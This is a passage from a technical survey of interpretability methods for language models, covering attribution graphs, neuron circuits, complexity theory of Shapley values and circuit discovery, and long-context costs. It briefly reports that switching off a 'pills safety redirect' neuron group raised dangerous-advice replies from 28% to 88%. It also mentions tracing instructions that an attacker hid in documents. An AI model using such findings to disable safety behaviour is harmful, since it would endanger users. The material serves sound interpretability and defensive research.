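A graph with frozen attention shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the word came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found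 many prompts on which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method to fill the gap, called QK attribution after the queries and keys that determine attention. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to an earlier token is a product of the two tokens' activations. If each token's activation is a sum of features, the score breaks down into one term for each pair:

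$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the attending token and the earlier token, u_i and u_j are their vectors, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. With a hundred active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs per head for every pair of tokens, so researchers look up only the heads and tokens that matter for an edge.

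For "Aunt Sally", one important pair was features for names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. When the team removed this feature from "Sally" in the important heads' attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the right option, and strengthening those features on a wrong option changed the model's prediction.

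Kamath and colleagues also had to change how they build the graph to find the heads behind an edge, because an edge between distant layers can pass through many combinations of heads. With 32 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, there are 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁵, routes across ten layers. To avoid this, they train a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few features, on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer.

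This requires another round of training, and the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer exactly linear. The method also scores each token separately, so it doesn't automatically show which competing tokens kept a head from attending to a given token. Neuronpedia now offers graphs that include attention, using a tool from the research group OpenMOSS, but CLT-Forge still freezes the attention patterns.

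### Graphs of raw neurons

Arora and colleagues, whose neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement came up earlier, avoid the training cost by using the model's own neurons as nodes. Previous comparisons had mostly measured the MLP's output, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons. Measuring the activations just before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When they also used RelP to choose the neurons, the circuits were about as small and faithful as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also reproduce the MLP exactly, so the graph has no error terms.

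The drawback of using MLP neurons as nodes is that nearly all of them are active on every token. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a 30-token prompt produces almost 14 million nodes, compared with a few thousand active transcoder features. Running a backward pass for each node would take far too long. RelP scores them all in a single backward pass, and the program calculates edges only for nodes that score above a threshold.

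Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder on measures of interpretability and graph quality. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result of Arora and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons with the highest activations, whereas Arora and colleagues kept those with the greatest estimated effect on the output and compared them with autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. Small circuits can also be hard to read, because a neuron with several meanings is hard to label.

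*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the labelling. Its program measures which input tokens activate each neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models describe each group. Labels usually come from the text around the tokens where a neuron is most active, but outside the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain a neuron's activation.

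To compare the descriptions with those of a human expert, the team used eight hand-picked groups of neurons from the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model read each description and predicted the neurons' inputs or effects. The scores are correlations with the true values:

| Neuron group | Inputs, human | Inputs, AI | Effects, human | Effects, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
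| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the AI because it had 20 attempts per group and kept the best-scoring one. Still, matching an expert on inputs is a good result for a process that needs no human time.

The groups also affected the model as their labels suggested. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The researchers also studied a prompt that sometimes makes the same model give dangerous advice about taking pills. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of replies with dangerous advice from 28% to 88%, although 21% of the replies were then incoherent. The researchers repeated their analyses on Qwen3 32B, more than twice as large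 as the largest model in the *circuit-tracer* tests.

### Two hours of reading

Building a graph with *circuit-tracer* takes at most a couple of minutes in these studies, but reading it takes much longer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B contains 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one. If only a quarter of the graphs are useful, each useful graph requires up to eight hours of reading.

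Much of this time goes to combining similar features into groups called supernodes. For example, three features may respond to "digital" in different contexts but have the same function on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering methods in 2025, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

Birardi and Paulo use a language model to write four or five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" for the Dallas example. They record where each feature is active on these prompts, then apply fixed rules to name the feature and assign it to a group, called a supernode. This takes only a few extra forward passes. For the Dallas graph, their program placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53. A human-labelled version had 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.30. The automated version covers more of the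 computation but leaves far more features for someone to check.

They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For each of 49 other states, they suppressed the features for that state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with the automated groups and 38 with the human-labelled ones, but for none with random features. The automated and human-labelled tests both took the features to suppress from the automated groups, so they compare the program with a person only on the features to amplify.

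The method worked less consistently on other facts. It changed the answer as intended in 73% of cases for pairs of US states, 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. A case counted as a success if any of several combinations of features worked, with the strength adjusted for each pair.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an even simpler approach that also produces useful labels. It groups features without considering their layer, their position in the prompt or the edges between them, all of which human readers use. The test covered one model and 15 reference graphs that people had already interpreted, so it is unclear how useful the labels would be on a graph that nobody has interpreted.

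## What complexity theory proves about both tasks

The methods described so far sample, approximate or search greedily, because computing the exact answer takes too long. Complexity theory can show whether a faster exact method is possible. The earlier argument that exact interactions require all 2ⁿ outputs applies only to methods that treat the model as a black box. An algorithm that also uses the model's weights might avoid computing most of these outputs, and such algorithms exist for some simple models.

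### NP-hard and #P-hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, it is easy to check that certain numbers from a list add up to 1,000, but finding them may mean searching through exponentially many combinations. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. The results below assume, as most computer scientists do, that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

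The class #P consists of problems that involve counting solutions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as determining whether any exist, and computer scientists believe it is much harder.

### Shapley values and missing words

SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values used as explanations. It has several variants, which treat missing words differently:

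- Baseline SHAP replaces them with a fixed neutral value, as masking does.
- Interventional SHAP replaces them with random values, chosen without regard to the words that remain, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional SHAP averages over inputs that contain the remaining words, weighted by how likely they are.

Interventional and conditional SHAP are identical when the inputs are statistically independent. For that case, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output over random inputs.

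The scores can't be easier to compute than the average output, because they add up to the output being explained minus that average. Suppose a classifier has three yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 for five of the eight combinations, including the one to explain. If all combinations are equally likely, the average output is 5/8, and the three scores add up to 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. Anyone who has the scores can therefore work out that the classifier accepts five combinations. With 100 inputs, the same method would count the accepted combinations among 2¹⁰⁰, and that counting is #P-hard for many kinds of models. Van den Broeck and colleagues compute the scores from n + 1 averages, each with slightly different input probabilities, by solving a system of linear equations.

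The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. It is #P-hard for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, and therefore also for neural networks with sigmoid units, since each unit is a logistic regression. The hardness comes from using the probability as the output. The log-odds are just the weighted sum, so their Shapley values are easy to compute.

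The counting argument doesn't apply to masking, because baseline scores add up to the output for the complete prompt minus the output for the fully masked one, which takes only two forward passes to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different proof, based on weighted voting. Suppose three parties have 4, 4 and 1 seats. If a bill needs 5 votes, the small party can decide the outcome by joining one of the large ones. If it needs 6, the small party never makes a difference. With many parties, it is hard to determine whether a given party ever matters. A sigmoid network can simulate such a vote among its inputs, and the exact Shapley value of an input would show whether that input ever matters.

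The table shows which variants the main results cover.

| Variant | Model | Inputs | Exact computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional or interventional | linear regression, decision trees | independent | polynomial time | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Conditional or interventional | logistic regression, sigmoid networks | independent | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
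| Conditional | a function that returns one of its inputs | naive Bayes (linked through one shared variable) | NP-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Baseline | linear regression, decision trees | any single input | polynomial time | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Baseline | sigmoid networks | any single input | no polynomial-time algorithm | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Baseline | tree ensembles that vote on a class | any single input | NP-hard | Marzouk and colleagues |

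None of these theorems is about transformers, but a transformer can also compute a weighted vote among its input words. Masking-based Shapley values should therefore be just as hard to compute for transformers in the worst case.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each input, again with independent inputs. When each input has only a few possible values, computing SHAP takes polynomial time if the model outputs the sum itself, but is #P-complete if it outputs only whether the sum passes a threshold. The threshold case is still manageable if the model's coefficients have few digits. For example, in a vote among 100 parties with at most 1,000 seats each, the total is at most 100,000, so a program can count how many coalitions reach each total instead of listing them all. This shortcut does not extend from a single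 weighted sum to a deep network.

### Why sampling still works

Permutation sampling can estimate Shapley values to within a chosen error for any model that outputs a probability. This is consistent with the hardness results, because sampling limits the absolute error but doesn't give the exact value.

Limiting the error as a percentage of the true score is much harder. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in general, even if it can use randomness and is allowed to fail a quarter of the time. The result covers conditional SHAP with independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no. It holds even for formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", where each alternative has at most two inputs and nothing is negated.

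The proof is simple for formulas that allow negation. It adds "or X" to any formula with 100 inputs, where X is a new input that is true in the case to explain. If the original formula is always true, X never matters and its score is zero. If the formula is false for exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, X has a positive score, which can be as small as 4 × 10⁻³³. An estimate within 50% of the true score would have to distinguish these two cases, which means detecting that one exception. An estimate that only has to be within 0.1 of the true score can be zero in both cases.

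This limit seldom matters in practice, because explaining a prompt doesn't require knowing that a word has a score of 10⁻³³. Arenas and colleagues also proved that, in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably determine which of two inputs has the higher score. This result may matter more, because a ranking of words with nearly equal scores may be wrong, although sampling can rank words whose scores are far apart.

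The theorems concern Shapley values, not lists of interactions. If most interactions are nonzero, a complete list is exponentially long, so no algorithm can write it out in polynomial time. If only a few are nonzero, the list is short, and computing the Shapley values from it takes only a little arithmetic.

### The smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of MLP layers. They treat each neuron as a component. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.

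Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the network, but there may be exponentially many circuits to try. If the circuit has to work for every possible input, even checking a proposal is hard, because it requires showing that no input makes the circuit and the network disagree. This version is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why some circuits look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

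A hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on one quantity, so the problem becomes manageable when that quantity is small. An example is checking whether a network's answer stays the same when any k neurons from a chosen list are removed. With 15 neurons on the list, trying every subset takes at most 32,768 runs, however many other neurons the network has. Such a check could reveal components that can substitute for each other, which patching one component at a time can miss.

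Searching for a small circuit is harder. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten neurons from 10,000. If the problem were fixed-parameter tractable in circuit size, finding a ten-neuron circuit might take only 2¹⁰ × 10,000, or about 10 million, steps. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. It remains W[1]-hard even if the network is also shallow and has few inputs and small weights.

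Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, such as 50, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size one chooses. Allowing a small chance of error doesn't make the problem easier. The results are similar in a setting closer to activation patching, where neurons outside the circuit take their values from different inputs instead of being set to zero.

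Counting the sufficient circuits for a single input is #P-complete. So when Edge Pruning finds different circuits from different random starts, there is no efficient general way to count the rest.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually want a circuit with no unnecessary parts, but this can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit using the logic circuit described earlier. That circuit outputs b by combining six parts: one outputs b, two output a, two output 1 if a and b differ, and one always outputs 0.

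| Kind | Requirement | Example | Checks needed for M elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one known part breaks the circuit | all six parts | about log₂ M |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1, 2 and 3 | up to about M² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | parts 2 and 4 | M, if adding parts never breaks a working circuit |
| Smallest | no circuit with fewer parts works | part 1 | up to 2ᴹ by trying every circuit |

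The set of parts 1, 2 and 3 is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out and can be removed together. The set of parts 2 and 4 is subset-minimal, since neither part is enough on its own, but it is not the smallest possible set because part 1 is enough on its own.

A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit by putting the model's parts in some order and looking for a point where keeping one more part makes the circuit work. In a six-part model where part 1 works alone, a search in the order 1 to 6 first keeps parts 1, 2 and 3, which work, and then only part 1, so it finds the smallest circuit after two checks. In the reverse order, nothing works until part 1 is added at the end, so the quasi-minimal circuit that the search returns is the entire model.

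ACDC's edge-by-edge search also passes through a quasi-minimal circuit. If the full model works and an empty circuit doesn't, at least one removal must fail during the search, and the circuit at that point contains an edge whose removal breaks it. But ACDC checks each edge only once, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC gives interesting results partly because quasi-minimal circuits have some of the same uses as the smallest circuit. Their analysis also helps explain why ACDC's circuits can contain superfluous parts.

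One greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never breaks a working circuit. The logic circuit doesn't meet this condition, because part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together do not. Language models may not meet it either, since some attention heads lower the model's score for the correct answer. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit without this condition, even for one input.

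Hadad and colleagues guarantee the condition with a stricter test of faithfulness. The circuit must work for every value the removed components can take within a given range. If that range includes their values in normal use, restoring a component cannot break the circuit, because the test has already covered that component's value.

With this stricter test, an algorithm can also search for the smallest circuit without trying every circuit. Suppose the model fails when component A is removed, and also when B and C are removed together. Every working circuit must then contain A and either B or C, so it has at least two components. If A and B are enough, they form a smallest circuit. The algorithm removes small groups of components to find the essential groups, whose removal makes the model fail. It then uses a solver to find the smallest set that includes a member of every essential group.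 This last step is also NP-hard, but modern solvers often handle it well.

### Circuits with proofs

To prove that a circuit is faithful, Hadad and colleagues join it to the full network so that both receive the same input. Verification software then checks that their outputs stay close for every small change to that input, not just for a sample of changes. They compared this with ordinary sampling in a greedy search, using image classifiers:

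| Dataset | Time, sampling | Sampled circuits that stay faithful | Time, proof | Components, sampling | Components, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 5.8 | 6.8 |

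More than half of the sampled circuits failed under some small change to the input. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, but finding them took thousands of times longer. The components were neurons for MNIST and image filters for the other datasets, and all the networks were tiny compared with a language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach, like related work that proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy, is still limited to small models because verification is hard to scale.

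*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a small transformer circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program for every input in a specified set. If the decisions differ, the solver can return a counterexample. The paper reports that starting from discovered circuits didn't work, so its method builds circuits that a solver can check. The paper doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models. Anani and colleagues' certificates for GPT-2 small cover a circuit's stability, not whether it reproduces the model.

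### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems concern only the hardest possible networks. The proofs construct networks that encode puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Many NP-hard problems are also manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search for a small circuit on one input can be translated into a logic problem for existing solvers, though the problem would be enormous for a model with billions of parameters.

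They reply that researchers know too little about the structure of trained networks to assume that it makes the problem easier. Worst-case analysis shows what is possible without such assumptions. They accept that helpful structure might exist, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Even if such structure exists, researchers would have to describe it before they could design algorithms with guarantees.

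The point about assumptions is persuasive, but the evidence from existing methods is weaker. A circuit can be unfaithful because of a wrong gradient estimate or too few prompts, and neither results from NP-hardness. The sparse interactions that SPEX relies on also show that trained models can be easier to analyze than the worst case. The theorems therefore rule out a fast method that works for every network, but not one that works for most trained models.

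### Comparing like with like

It is common to say that extracting interactions takes exponential time while finding circuits is cheap. This compares an exact task with a relaxed one. Both kinds of explanation have an exact version that is intractable in general and a relaxed version that is feasible:

| Explanation | Exact task | Relaxed task |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ passes by masking | error below 0.1: about 164,000 passes for 100 variables |
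| Interactions | 2ⁿ passes by masking | the strongest few: about 1,300 to 31,500 passes for 100 variables |
| Circuits | smallest circuit: NP-complete even for one input | ACDC: up to 32,923 checks for GPT-2 small; EAP: 3 passes per prompt pair |

Among the relaxed methods, finding circuits doesn't always take less compute than extracting interactions. With 50 prompts, ACDC can take far more passes on GPT-2 small than ProxySPEX needs to explain one prompt with 100 variables. Attribution patching takes much less compute than either, but it has no general limit on its error. Permutation sampling has an error limit for any model with a bounded output. SPEX and ProxySPEX fall between these two, since their accuracy depends on sparsity.

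## How the costs grow with prompt length

Most of the experiments so far used prompts of ten to about a thousand words. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt limit of a million tokens as standard for leading models. A longer prompt makes each forward pass slower, and many methods also need more passes.

### Three lengths compared

On the 70-billion-parameter model used throughout, one forward pass takes about 0.03 seconds for 100 tokens, 0.3 seconds for 1,000 and 50 seconds for 100,000. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the time by about 175 rather than 100, because attention adds roughly three-quarters to the rest of the computation at 100,000 tokens.

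The table gives the cost of one explanation in forward passes at each length, with the time on one H100 in brackets.

| Method | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰¹⁰³ |
| SPEX, fixed number of strong coefficients | 31,488 (15 minutes) | 43,008 (3.4 hours) | 66,048 (38 days) |
| SPEX, strong coefficients growing with n | 31,488 (15 minutes) | 430,000 (1.4 days) | 66 million (100 years) |
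| ProxySPEX | 5,315 (2.5 minutes) | 79,726 (6 hours) | 13.3 million (21 years) |
| Attribution patching | 3 (0.1 seconds) | 3 (1 second) | 3.4 (3 minutes) |
| Attribution graph, 7,500 features | 375 (10 seconds) | 375 (2 minutes) | 1,000 (14 hours) |
| Attribution graph, all active features | 500 (14 seconds) | 5,000 (24 minutes) | 1.4 million (2 years) |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

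- The masking methods treat every token as an input variable.
- SPEX uses b = 8 and t = 5, so it looks for interactions of up to five tokens.
- ProxySPEX uses α = 8. Butler and colleagues tested this budget on at most 512 variables.
- Attribution patching scores components, not edges, on one pair of prompts.
- The transcoder for the attribution graph already exists, and 100 features are active at each token.
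- A backward pass for the graph takes a twentieth as much work as a forward pass on short prompts, as estimated earlier. At 100,000 tokens it takes about a seventh, because it still has to send signals through the frozen attention patterns.

The backward pass in attribution patching reaches the memory limit described earlier, even though the method's cost appears almost unaffected by prompt length. At 100,000 tokens, the method would also return about 260 billion neuron scores.

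The 14-hour attribution graph would leave out most of the prompt, which limits its usefulness. It has 7,500 features for 100,000 tokens, or about one for every 13 tokens. Keeping all ten million active features would avoid this, but the table of edges between them would take up 400 terabytes.

### Sentences, paragraphs and documents

Masking methods can avoid much of this growth by using larger variables. Suppose the 100,000 tokens form 50 documents, each with ten paragraphs and 80 sentences. ProxySPEX would then need these budgets:

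| Variable | n | Possible pairs | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 100,000 | 5 billion | 13.3 million | 21 years |
| Sentence | 4,000 | 8 million | 383,000 | 7 months |
| Paragraph | 500 | 124,750 | 35,900 | 20 days |
| Document | 50 | 1,225 | 2,260 | 31 hours |

The price is a loss of detail. The interaction between two documents A and B is the sum of every smaller interaction that involves both:

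$$I(A,B)=\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq A\cup B\\ S\cap A\neq\varnothing,\;S\cap B\neq\varnothing}} I(S).$$

Each pair of documents contains 6,400 pairs of sentences, with one sentence from each document. Summing the interactions across these sentence pairs doesn't show which pairs matter. If one pair contributes +2 and another −2, they cancel and the documents appear not to interact.

Each document's own score combines the interactions within it, so they can't be identified separately. Each document has 3,160 pairs of sentences, which makes 158,000 such pairs across the 50 documents, or 2% of the total. These pairs probably matter more than their 2% share, since neighbouring sentences often depend on each other.

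A hierarchical search recovers some of the detail by splitting only the important parts. Kang and colleagues describe two earlier methods that start with paragraphs and then move on to sentences or words, though neither computes interactions. ProxySPEX could use the same approach to find interactions. In the example, it would first test the 50 documents with 2,260 passes. If three documents mattered, it would then test their 240 sentences with about 15,200 more, for a total of about 17,400. These passes would take ten days instead of seven months.

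The second stage must also handle the other 47 documents. Leaving them visible mixes their effects into the measured interactions, as the frozen words did in the ten-word studies. Deleting them shortens the prompt to 6,000 tokens and the second stage to about seven hours, but the result explains the model's behaviour on a different prompt.

### Parts that look unimportant alone

A hierarchical search can discard a part of the input before measuring how it interacts with other parts. In "never fails to impress", "fails" has the lowest Shapley value, so a search that keeps only the two highest-scoring words drops it and misses the strongest interaction in the phrase, which involves "fails".

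Whether a search makes this mistake depends on how it scores each part. Suppose the question is where a project's supplier is based. One document names the supplier and another gives the supplier's city, so the output rises by 4 only if both are visible. The table shows the score either document would get in this case and two others.

| Pair of documents | Shown alone | Removed from the full prompt | Average over random masks |
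|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Each misleads the model without the other | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, either document alone lowers the output by 2, and adding the other brings it back to 0. The interaction between them is 4, but each has an average effect of 0. Every scoring method in the table therefore gives one of the pairs a score of 0 and could discard both of its documents.

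Averaging over random masks handles the two most likely cases, but it tends to make interactions among many parts harder to detect. If an answer needs five documents, an effect of 4 gives each document an average score of 0.25, which may be too small to distinguish from noise.

Searching for interactions at the document level, instead of scoring documents one by one, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it for ProxySPEX, whose decision trees have trouble finding a combination if none of its members has an effect alone. A researcher can still check the result by masking everything the search discarded and running one more pass. If the output changes, the search missed something.

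### Reusing the start of a prompt

In a left-to-right language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If several prompts begin with the same 500 tokens, a program can therefore process those tokens once, store their keys and values, and reuse them for each prompt. This is called prefix caching.

Caching helps most when the masked words come at the end. Suppose a researcher wants all the interactions among ten words in a 100-token question that follows a 100,000-token document. Without caching, the 1,024 passes take 14 hours. With caching, the model processes the document once in 50 seconds and then processes only the question, at about 0.07 seconds per masked version, for a total of about two minutes. For a 70-billion-parameter model with eight key-value heads per layer, the stored keys and values take up about 33 GB.

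Caching saves little computation for SPEX or ProxySPEX when any part of the prompt can be masked. Each random mask hides about half the variables, so two masked prompts usually differ within the first few variables. With 100 variables and 5,315 random masks, a masked prompt can reuse cached work for only about its first 11 variables on average, even if the program stores every beginning that occurs more than once. With 1,000 variables and 79,726 masks, the average is about 15 variables, or 1.5% of the prompt.

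Caching helps more when sentences are removed one at a time. On average, half the prompt comes before the removed sentence, and the computation for that half can be reused, so caching saves a little under half the work at 100,000 tokens.

Storing each document's activations separately, then combining those of the visible documents, may leave some of a masked document's influence in place. If document 3 came before document 30 in the original prompt, the stored activations for document 30 may already contain information from document 3. Models such as DistilBERT can't use prefix caching at all, because each of their tokens also attends to later ones.

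### Circuits with token positions

Many circuit methods ignore token positions. They add up an edge's scores across the prompt and then keep or remove the edge at every position, so a longer prompt does not add edges.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two errors caused by adding up an edge's scores across words. An edge that scores 100 at one word and −100 at another gets a total of zero, although it is important at both. An edge with a small effect at every word can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word. On IOI in GPT-2 small, letting scores cancel changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 4%.

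Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. Ordinary edge attribution patching covers only edges within one position, so PEAP adds edges that carry information between positions through attention. To score one of these added edges, PEAP replaces the key, query or value involved with its corrupted version, recalculates the attention head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output.

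The edges within positions grow in proportion to the prompt length, and those between positions grow with its square. These are the approximate numbers for a model with the layout of Llama 3 8B:

| Tokens | Edges within positions | Edges between positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 million | 0.4 million |
| 1,000 | 1.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 100,000 | 159 billion | 15 trillion |

The first row is close to the average of 25.7 million edges that Haklay and colleagues report for IOI prompts. Storing one score per edge at 32-bit precision would take about 12 GB for 1,000 tokens and 62 TB for 100,000.

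On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this difference arises because each edge in an ordinary circuit is counted once for each of the prompt's roughly 12 tokens. The position-aware circuits also did better on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama 3 8B.

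Positions are harder to compare across prompts when the prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore group tokens into spans that have the same role in every prompt. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They then add up the token-level scores for each pair of spans and build a circuit with one position per span. Dividing a 1,000-token prompt into 20 spans would reduce the Llama graph from 3.1 billion edges to about 33 million.

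Language models can choose the spans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well enough for its spans to be usable, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B failed to apply the spans reliably. Claude's results improved when it also received a list of the tokens that most influenced the model under study. On Greater-Than, Claude used the list to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as human researchers had done. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-made spans, and slightly more faithful on IOI in Llama 3 8B.

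Spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so even IOI needed two datasets, one for each order of the names. All the test prompts were only one or two sentences long. For a long document, a researcher could use paragraphs as spans, but positive and negative scores within a paragraph could cancel out again.

### Attribution graphs stop at short prompts

Published attribution graphs mostly cover short prompts. Rosser and colleagues noted that many recent interpretability studies explicitly left contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work. *CodeCircuit*, from February 2026, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or roughly 140 tokens of ordinary English, and traced at most ten possible next tokens per graph.

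*CodeCircuit* uses the shape of each line's graph to predict which lines of a program are wrong. Within this limit, on Python programs of 10 to 30 lines, the chance that it ranked a wrong line as more suspicious than a correct one rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as the programs became longer and harder. The paper still names the computation needed to build graphs as the method's main limitation.

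### Tracing through long contexts

Several methods handle longer inputs by giving less detailed explanations. *Stream*, for example, covers only attention. A full table of attention weights for one head and 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB at 16-bit precision, so the 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B would need about 5.4 TB.

Rosser and colleagues avoid storing these tables by searching for the strongest links. They divide the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block, the algorithm splits the earlier text into k sections, keeps the most promising ones, and halves them repeatedly until k blocks remain. A binary search then finds the smallest k for which the model still produces the same next two tokens. For a text of T tokens, the time grows in proportion to T log T and the memory in proportion to T. One run takes less time than two ordinary forward passes.

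The algorithm removed 97% to 99% of the attention links on reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It removed 90% to 96% on texts of up to 20,000 tokens with one relevant fact hidden in them, and left a visible path from the fact to the answer. With heavier pruning, Gemma 3 1B often failed to retrieve the fact from texts longer than 8,000 tokens, especially when the fact was near the end.

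The result is at most part of a circuit, since it leaves out the MLPs. Keeping the same two tokens is also a weak test, because the second token is often easy to guess from the first.

Context-attribution methods instead aim to identify which passages in a long context led to the answer. Kang and colleagues describe ContextCite as masking passages and fitting a LASSO regression to the outputs. *TracLLM* (2025) uses an informed search to make existing attribution methods faster and more accurate on long contexts. It says that Shapley values require too much computation or aren't accurate enough in that setting. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights. After an attacker has hidden instructions in a document, these methods can help find the responsible text. They score individual passages and don't identify interactions or circuits.

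### Explaining a long answer

Most methods were designed to explain one token, so answers of several thousand tokens are a further problem. Masking methods keep the original answer fixed, so the model can score all its tokens in a single pass. A 5,000-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt makes that pass about six times as long, and SPEX then takes 21 hours instead of 3.4.

But the earlier words of a fixed answer contain clues to the later ones. If a model first writes that Dallas is in Texas and then answers "Austin", masking "Dallas" in the prompt hardly affects the probability of "Austin", because the reasoning already mentions Texas.

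Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, using a method that traces a score back through the model. On a retrieval task with Qwen3 8B, the top-scoring 10% of tokens included 26% of the relevant input tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first. The reasoning tokens received over 90% of the total score.

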